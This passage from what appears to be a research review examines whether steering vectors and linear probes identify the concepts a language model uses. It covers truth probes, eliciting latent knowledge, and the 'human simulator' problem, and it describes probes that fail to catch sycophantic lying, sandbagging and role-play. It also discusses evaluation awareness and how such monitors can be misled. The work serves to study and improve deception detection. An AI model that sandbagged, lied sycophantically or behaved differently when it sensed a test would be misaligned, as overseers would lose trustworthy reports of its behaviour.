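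They compared the scores by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average size of d was between 0.06 and 0.19 in all ten combinations of model and trait. Two independent samples of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so most of these differences could be chance. With 50 random vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and three of the ten exceeded 0.2.

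One exception came in a test of different kinds of prompts, where Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts similar to those that had produced v. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers' scores. But d divides by the standard deviation, so more variable scores should usually make it smaller.

Even a perfect match between v and v + u would be weak evidence about null spaces, because a random vector perpendicular to v may be far from the null space of J. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the direction that most affects formality, so adding it would barely change formality even if J had no null space.

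The size of u relative to v matters too. The formula for v does not set its length to 1, and the paper doesn't report how long it was. Adding u would turn v by 45 degrees if v had length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if v had length 10, in which case the two steering vectors would be almost the same.

In a separate test on the logits, Venkatesh and Kurapath used random vectors as long as v. They measured how far v moved the logits, how much further the logits moved when u was added, and the distance between the logits under v and under another random vector. The table shows four of the ten combinations. The predicted column gives the distance calculated with Pythagoras's theorem, assuming that v and the random vector move the logits in perpendicular directions.

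| Model and trait | Change from v | Further change from u | v against a random vector, predicted | v against a random vector, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 59.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 163.6 | 165.9 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 135.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 239.1 | 226.7 |

If u were in the null space, its column would contain zeros. But across all ten combinations, u moved the logits 54 to 105 percent as far as v did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that adding u always made less difference than replacing v with a random vector. Pythagoras's theorem already predicts this, because replacing v removes its effect as well as adding a new one. The predicted distance is within about 15 percent of the measured one in every case.

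They also compared v with a vector from another method, the first principal component of the representations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the absolute value of Cohen's d never exceeded 0.26. The cosine of −0.54 was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing it would give a cosine of +0.54 and, to first order, the opposite effect on sentiment. Because the result depends on this arbitrary sign, it is poor evidence that the two methods found equivalent directions.

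Similar trait scores could mean that both vectors worked equally well or that neither had much effect on the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that steering reliably shifted behaviour, and a plot of trait scores includes a strength of zero, but they report no effect size for v compared with no steering. The logit test shows that v changed the outputs, but not that it changed them in the intended way.

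### Control of behaviour and identification of a concept

A simpler argument for non-uniqueness does not require J to have a null space. A trait score is a single number. If g is its gradient with respect to h, then adding v changes the score by about g·v, so all vectors with the same g·v work about equally well. These vectors fill a space of n − 1 dimensions, and some are perpendicular to each other. For example, if g = (½, ½, ½, ½), then (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) each raise the score by about 1, as g itself does. These vectors may have quite different side effects, which a test of that one trait would miss.

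Experiments with trained steering vectors are more convincing than the random additions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied tasks such as learning that "City 12345" stands for London. The obvious steering vector, the activation for London minus the activation for the code name, worked well in early layers. Training a vector for the task usually produced a very different one, and training from another random seed produced another, with low cosine similarity between them. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), vectors for five traits, including autonomy and persistence, had pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.086 but influenced overlapping behaviour.

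Non-uniqueness undermines the claim that a successful steering vector is the model's concept. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of image-and-text models, tests whether directions affect the outputs to establish that the model uses them to represent concepts. An effect on the outputs shows that the model doesn't ignore a direction, but not that it uses this direction rather than one of the many others with the same effect.

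The model may not normally use the direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen when researchers copy part of one input's representation into another's. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 or −1 depending on a concept, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, though later layers would respond if it changed. Replacing the component of (1, 0) along (1, 1)/√2 with that of (−1, 0) gives (0, −1), which changes the second coordinate and therefore the output. Copying the whole representation would give (−1, 0) and would not change the output.

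*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites such a case in a real model. Copying along one direction reduced the measured logit difference by 46.7 percent, while the figure for copying the entire output of that part of the network was −8 percent. Limiting the size of the edit does not prevent this, because the edit is already no larger than the natural difference between the two inputs. A steering vector can activate an unused pathway more directly, by adding to the second coordinate.

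Choosing the shortest vector with a given effect would make the steering vector unique to first order. But length depends on the coordinates, so this choice would bring back the ambiguity that fixing them had removed.

Engineers can still use v to change behaviour. Someone who wants more formal emails needs a vector that makes them more formal without unacceptable side effects, even if many other vectors would do the same. Steering has other problems, however. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less well when the differences between individual training pairs point in different directions. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a direction that detects a concept can suppress it when used for steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that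 components perpendicular to the concept's direction help or hinder steering depending on the input, although it cannot observe this structure directly. Since J also varies between inputs, two vectors that behave alike on the test prompts may behave differently on other prompts.

### The same ambiguity in probes

Probes have a similar ambiguity, which depends on how the representations vary instead of how the outputs respond. If the representations never vary along a direction u, adding u to the probe's weights changes every score by the same amount, and adjusting the probe's constant can cancel the change. In practice the variation is usually small rather than zero, as it was for Ying and colleagues' truth probes. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) have a cosine of only 0.20, but their scores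 have a correlation of 0.999.

Venkatesh and Kurapath measured this ambiguity when they estimated the null space. They computed the covariance matrix of the representations, not the Jacobian, and counted the singular values above 0.01, finding 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama. However, they used only 200 prompts, and 200 points can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95 percent of the directions would have appeared to be in the null space in any model of that width.

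A direction along which the representations vary little can still have a large effect on the outputs. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions with the largest average effect can account for almost none of the variance in the representations, or for almost all of it. For instance, if every test prompt is in English, the representations may barely vary along the second coordinate, even if moving along it would switch the model to French. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 5) would agree on all the test prompts, but adding their weights as steering vectors could produce very different text. Their scores would also differ by 5 on a new input that moved the second coordinate by 1.

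## Whether the decoded concept is what the model knows

The last premise of the argument from linear readouts is that the readout one finds is what the model knows. Results about coordinates cannot establish this premise, because a probe's readout can stay the same under every change of coordinates and still represent the wrong concept.

### Labels that fit two readouts

Suppose two readouts, f₁ and f₂, agree on every labelled representation but disagree on some unlabelled representation h*. Let g be any invertible change of coordinates, linear or not. The converted readouts, f₁∘g⁻¹ and f₂∘g⁻¹, return f₁(h) and f₂(h) when applied to g(h), so they still agree on every labelled example and still disagree at g(h*). Changing coordinates therefore does not help the labels distinguish between the two readouts.

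The direct translator and the human simulator can be such a pair. Let t be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and −1 if it isn't. Let s be 1 if a person who watched the video would believe the diamond is there, and −1 otherwise. If people label only cases where nobody is fooled, t equals s in every labelled case. In the coordinates (t, s), the probe (1, 0) reads t and the probe (0, 1) reads s. After a change of coordinates by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), these probes become (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1).

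| | Labelled, diamond present | Labelled, diamond missing | Unlabelled tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old coordinates (t, s) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| New coordinates | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Score of the truth probe, old and new | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Score of the belief probe, old and new | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Stretching a coordinate can change which of the probes a fitting procedure selects. A maximum-margin classifier fitted to the labelled points in the old coordinates has weights (0.5, 0.5) and scores the tampering case 0, which is undecided. If we stretch the belief coordinate threefold, the labelled points become (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the weights become (0.1, 0.3). The tampering case is now at (−1, 3) and scores 0.8, which wrongly indicates that the diamond is there. Stretching the truth coordinate threefold instead gives −0.8, the correct answer. The classifier gives more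 weight to whichever coordinate varies more across the labelled points, whether or not that is the truth coordinate.

Language models can represent both facts and a character's beliefs linearly, at least in simple stories. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B stories such as one in which a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They trained linear probes on individual attention heads to read whether a statement about the milk was true and whether Noor would think so. The probes read the facts accurately from many heads. They found nothing about Noor's belief in most heads, but were over 80 percent accurate on her belief in a group of middle-layer heads. Some heads encoded both.

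If Noor sees the swap, her belief matches the facts, so labels from such stories alone could not show whether a probe had found her belief or the facts. The directions also influence the model's answers. When Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral towards "true for the character, false in fact", its accuracy on one set of questions about mistaken characters rose from 33 to 66 percent. But a story character is an easier case than a human supervisor, because the story states what the character saw.

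*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a similar pair of concepts in models that judge whether a mathematical problem is solvable. Linear probes could decode both a model's knowledge of a problem's solvability and its stated judgment, and the stated judgment was easier to decode in every model. When labels don't distinguish two concepts, a fitting procedure may well find the one that is easier to decode.

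### Probes on models trained to make mistakes

Experiments with deliberately flawed models give some reason for optimism. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to make 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error if it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, a model with Bob in its prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

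The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model learned to give. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two often differ. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would reproduce Bob's errors.

Most probes from middle layers tracked the truth instead. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which combines the representations of a question followed by each of its two possible answers. It recovered 89 percent of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method recovered 75 percent of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. The floor was 0.53, for a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, for a probe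 trained on Alice's correct ones. For two datasets, the floor and ceiling were too close for the percentage to be informative. For the others, the percentage recovered ranged from 40 for science questions to 92 for the sentiment of reviews.

Probes from later layers sometimes matched the model's output rather than the truth, although the truth was still linearly readable there. A final-layer probe trained on correct labels from Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. Training on labels from Alice's prompts did not guarantee that a probe would use this information. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer where a probe comes close to its best performance on familiar examples, a rule that needs no labels from untruthful contexts.

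The experiment rules out the possibility that the probe predicts the model's own output rather than the truth. But the probe could still be predicting what Alice would say, because Alice is right in every example. A real supervisor makes mistakes, and a probe that had learned to predict the supervisor would repeat them.

### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, one might try to find the truth without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a probe whose answers are logically consistent.

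1. Turn each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No".
2. Compute the representations of both texts, then standardise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that the final word itself no longer separates them.
3. Train a linear probe, followed by a function that turns its score into a probability, to minimise the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ the probability that the "No" text is true. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from always answering one half. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

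Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let q be 1 if a question begins with "What" and 0 otherwise, and set p⁺ = q and p⁻ = 1 − q. The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, but the probe reads only the first word of the question. They also proved that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be altered to give any other classification of the questions without changing its loss.

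The theorems do not show that a linear probe can express such a feature or that training would find it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and applied contrast-consistent search to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50 percent, the level of chance, and many of the probes detected "Banana" perfectly. In another test, each prompt mentioned whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. Two simpler unsupervised methods made the same mistakes.

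It is surprising that a linear probe can do this, because the task requires the product of two features, the appended word and the label. To have a low loss, the probe must output "true" for the positive version of a banana review and "false" for the negative version, and the reverse for a shed review. According to a reply to a forum post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, language models store such products along separate directions, just as a network can store a, b and ab in three coordinates. Standardising removes the label's direction but leaves the product's direction.

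In their post, Farquhar and colleagues argue that consistency could hold equally for the direct translator and the human simulator. They expect capable models to simulate many other agents and to represent those agents' knowledge much as they represent their own. This is still a conjecture. The team looked for probes that had picked up the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but the only such probes they found were inconsistent and inaccurate. They say they would change their minds if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge.

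The evidence from the quirky models is mixed. Probes trained with contrast-consistent search rarely copied the model's output in Bob's contexts, which is encouraging. But the method recovered 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15 percent when trained on all questions, so it could not benefit from the unlabelled examples that were supposed to be its advantage.

### When a truth probe fails on new inputs

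A truth probe that works on one set of inputs and fails on another may be detecting a related concept, such as what the user expects to hear. In that case, some other linear probe works on both sets. Alternatively, the representation of truth may change between the sets, and each set may then need its own linear probe. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by fitting one probe to labelled examples from both sets and testing it on held-out examples.

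Ying and colleagues ran this test for truthfulness in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) worked well on the other four. The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the instruction and counts as a lie.

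The probes' AUROC of 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying shows that they did not consistently track either literal truth or whether the model was following its instructions. A probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, because the dataset's labels reverse the truth, and a probe that tracked instruction-following would have one near 1.

A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so a suitable linear readout existed. The earlier failures therefore came from the choice of concept, not from a representation that no fixed probe could read. However, the joint probe was trained on labelled examples of both kinds of lying, and no such examples would exist for a form of deception that people have not yet recognised.

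Training a model as a chat assistant seems to make this problem worse. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was only 0.62 for the model with 70 billion parameters and 0.59 for the one with 8 billion.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) also traced failures to the choice of direction. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's AUROC was 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They then used labelled sandbagging examples to choose about 14 of the top 100 principal components, but still fitted the probe's weights only to role-played deception. The AUROC on sandbagging rose to 0.832.

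Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without such labels, by asking a language model which ones seemed to describe deception in general. This closed 25 percent of the gap for sandbagging and 78 percent for false reports about insider trading. They did not test whether the chosen components affect the model's behaviour. Principal components depend on the coordinates, so stretching the coordinates might change which directions the method selects.

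Probes trained to detect truth in affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, depending on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an AUROC near 0 on the negated statements, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

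A simple model would explain this. Let m be 1 if the city and the country match and −1 if they don't, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The statement is true exactly when mp = 1. If the early layers have computed m but not yet the product, a probe trained on affirmative statements reads m and gets every negated statement wrong. Later layers compute the product, so a linear probe can then read whether the statement is true.

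The measurements fit this account fairly well. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth, while a stable direction, which keeps its meaning under negation, explained about 10 percent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 percent, and in later layers the stable direction dominated. So the stable direction is weak in early layers, where broader training data may help less than choosing a later layer. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable at later layers for arithmetic and counting than for simple facts, so no single layer will suit every kind of statement.

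### Representations that change during a conversation

Probes can also fail within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality probe in Gemma 3 27B to yes-or-no questions with correct and incorrect answers. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a few examples of reversed answers, the probe scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones.

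This could mean that the probe had learned which answer was appropriate rather than which was correct. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, still labelled according to the facts, and the resulting probe was unaffected by the reversal. The original failure was thus another case of the probe picking out the wrong concept, which broader training data corrected.

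The improved probe still failed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed a scripted conversation in which the model talks about the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Scores for basic science questions hardly changed, but incorrect answers to questions about chakras began to score higher than correct ones. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78 percent to 0. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect, although "correct" is harder to define there. In a scripted debate about consciousness, the scores switched back and forth as the model played each side.

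These reversals look more like the result of a representation that changes with context. Suppose the representation contains r, which is 1 or −1 depending on the role the model is playing, and the product rt, where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A probe that reads rt is right in one role and wrong in the other, and no linear probe on these two coordinates can read t in both. This is the four-point example again, with the conversation moving the model between the two halves of the square.

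The experiments do not prove that Gemma works this way. The improved probe had no training examples from the conversations it failed on, so the model might also store t along a direction that the fit missed. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and they measured the representation after the model had processed "Yes" or "No", when the representation may mainly reflect whether that answer suits the role. They favour role-play over a change in the model's knowledge as the explanation, partly because science-fiction stories on similar themes had a much weaker effect.

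In separate experiments, the same steering intervention also had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in some conversations. A steering vector that makes answers more factual at the start may therefore make them less factual later, even though the network's weights and coordinates have not changed.

Other evidence suggests that playing a role often leaves the truth readable. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They scored statements that the figure would have believed but that are false today, on a scale where the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one at 1. Fine-tuning the model to answer in character raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05, although the model adopted the character's identity in 98 percent of its answers. It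 stood by such claims only 14 percent of the time when challenged.

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model misbehave broadly, had a larger effect. Probe scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56 percent of the time. The training also rotated the truth direction by about 55 degrees, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model. The increases were as large or larger with the original probe, so the rotation did not cause them.

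The two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher than similar falsehoods the character would have rejected. Role-play therefore shifted the scores in the same direction as in Gemma, but usually not far enough to reverse them. Gemma's scores may have reversed because its conversations had discussed the claims being scored. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probes might track how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

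A monitor could try to track the model's role as well as the truth. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) proposes that probes aimed at a model's current persona may generalise better than probes trained on the full representation. If the truth is stored as a product with the role, a probe that multiplies the two could recover the truth, but fitting it would require correct labels from conversations in both roles.

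### Broader data, text-only baselines and causal tests

Broader training data is the most direct remedy for a wrong choice of concept. Each new label rules out the rival concepts that conflict with it. But as with staged tampering, a probe that simulates a more careful observer may still fit all the labels. Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained probes may miss new types of deception.

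Variety in the prompts also matters more than their quantity. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build such a probe from the difference between prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, which gave 36 pairs, and wrapped them around identical tasks. Directions built from the same pair on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built from different pairs.

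Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, changing only the wording for ordinary use also reversed the correlation between a model's size and its score, from +0.94 to −0.82. Noël calculated how reliably the scores compare models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one pair of prompts, reliability was 0.018. It would rise only to 0.021 with unlimited test questions, but to 0.541 with unlimited pairs of prompts.

Researchers without labels for the difficult cases can still look for unusual ones. Mallen and colleagues measured how the probe scores from all layers vary together on Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts that departed from this pattern. The method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. It can show that an answer may be untrustworthy, but it can't identify the right answer.

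A text-only baseline tests whether a probe detects more than the words of the prompt. Tsatsos compared his probes for harmful requests with a classifier that uses only short sequences of characters. He trained both on XSTest, then tested them on OR-Bench and on types of XSTest prompts that were not in the training data.

| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
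|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

The probes had a clear advantage on XSTest, but it nearly disappeared for Llama on OR-Bench. The probes flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, so they were not simply oversensitive. Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect the appearance of harm, a related concept that a hasty human reader might also confuse with harm. However, the OR-Bench labels come from automated moderation, so some apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

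Noël used a related control, a direction built to contain no information about evaluation, and it still reproduced a substantial part of published scores for evaluation awareness. The usual test set compares artificial multiple-choice questions with real user requests, which differ in many ways besides whether they are evaluations.

A probe that fails to beat such baselines has probably learned something superficial. Beating them does not rule out a human simulator, because predicting what a person would believe also takes more than counting words.

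Causal tests check whether the model uses the direction a probe found. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. The general direction is therefore useful for detection but not for steering. The effects were small, and steering mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured.

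The direction that detects a concept best is not always the one that steers best. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared directions found by logistic regression and by the difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression detected better and the difference of means steered better. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. They also found that two measures of steering, one based on the model's perception and one on its behaviour, could disagree completely.

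Even a perfect causal test might favour the human simulator. If training rewards a model for saying what people believe, its answers depend on the belief direction, so steering along that direction would change them, while steering along the truth direction might not. A better test would measure the effect of steering on outputs that depend on the facts, such as a prediction of what a second camera would show if nobody had tampered with it. Steering along the truth direction should then have the larger effect, but this test requires people to know of a camera that the tampering cannot reach.
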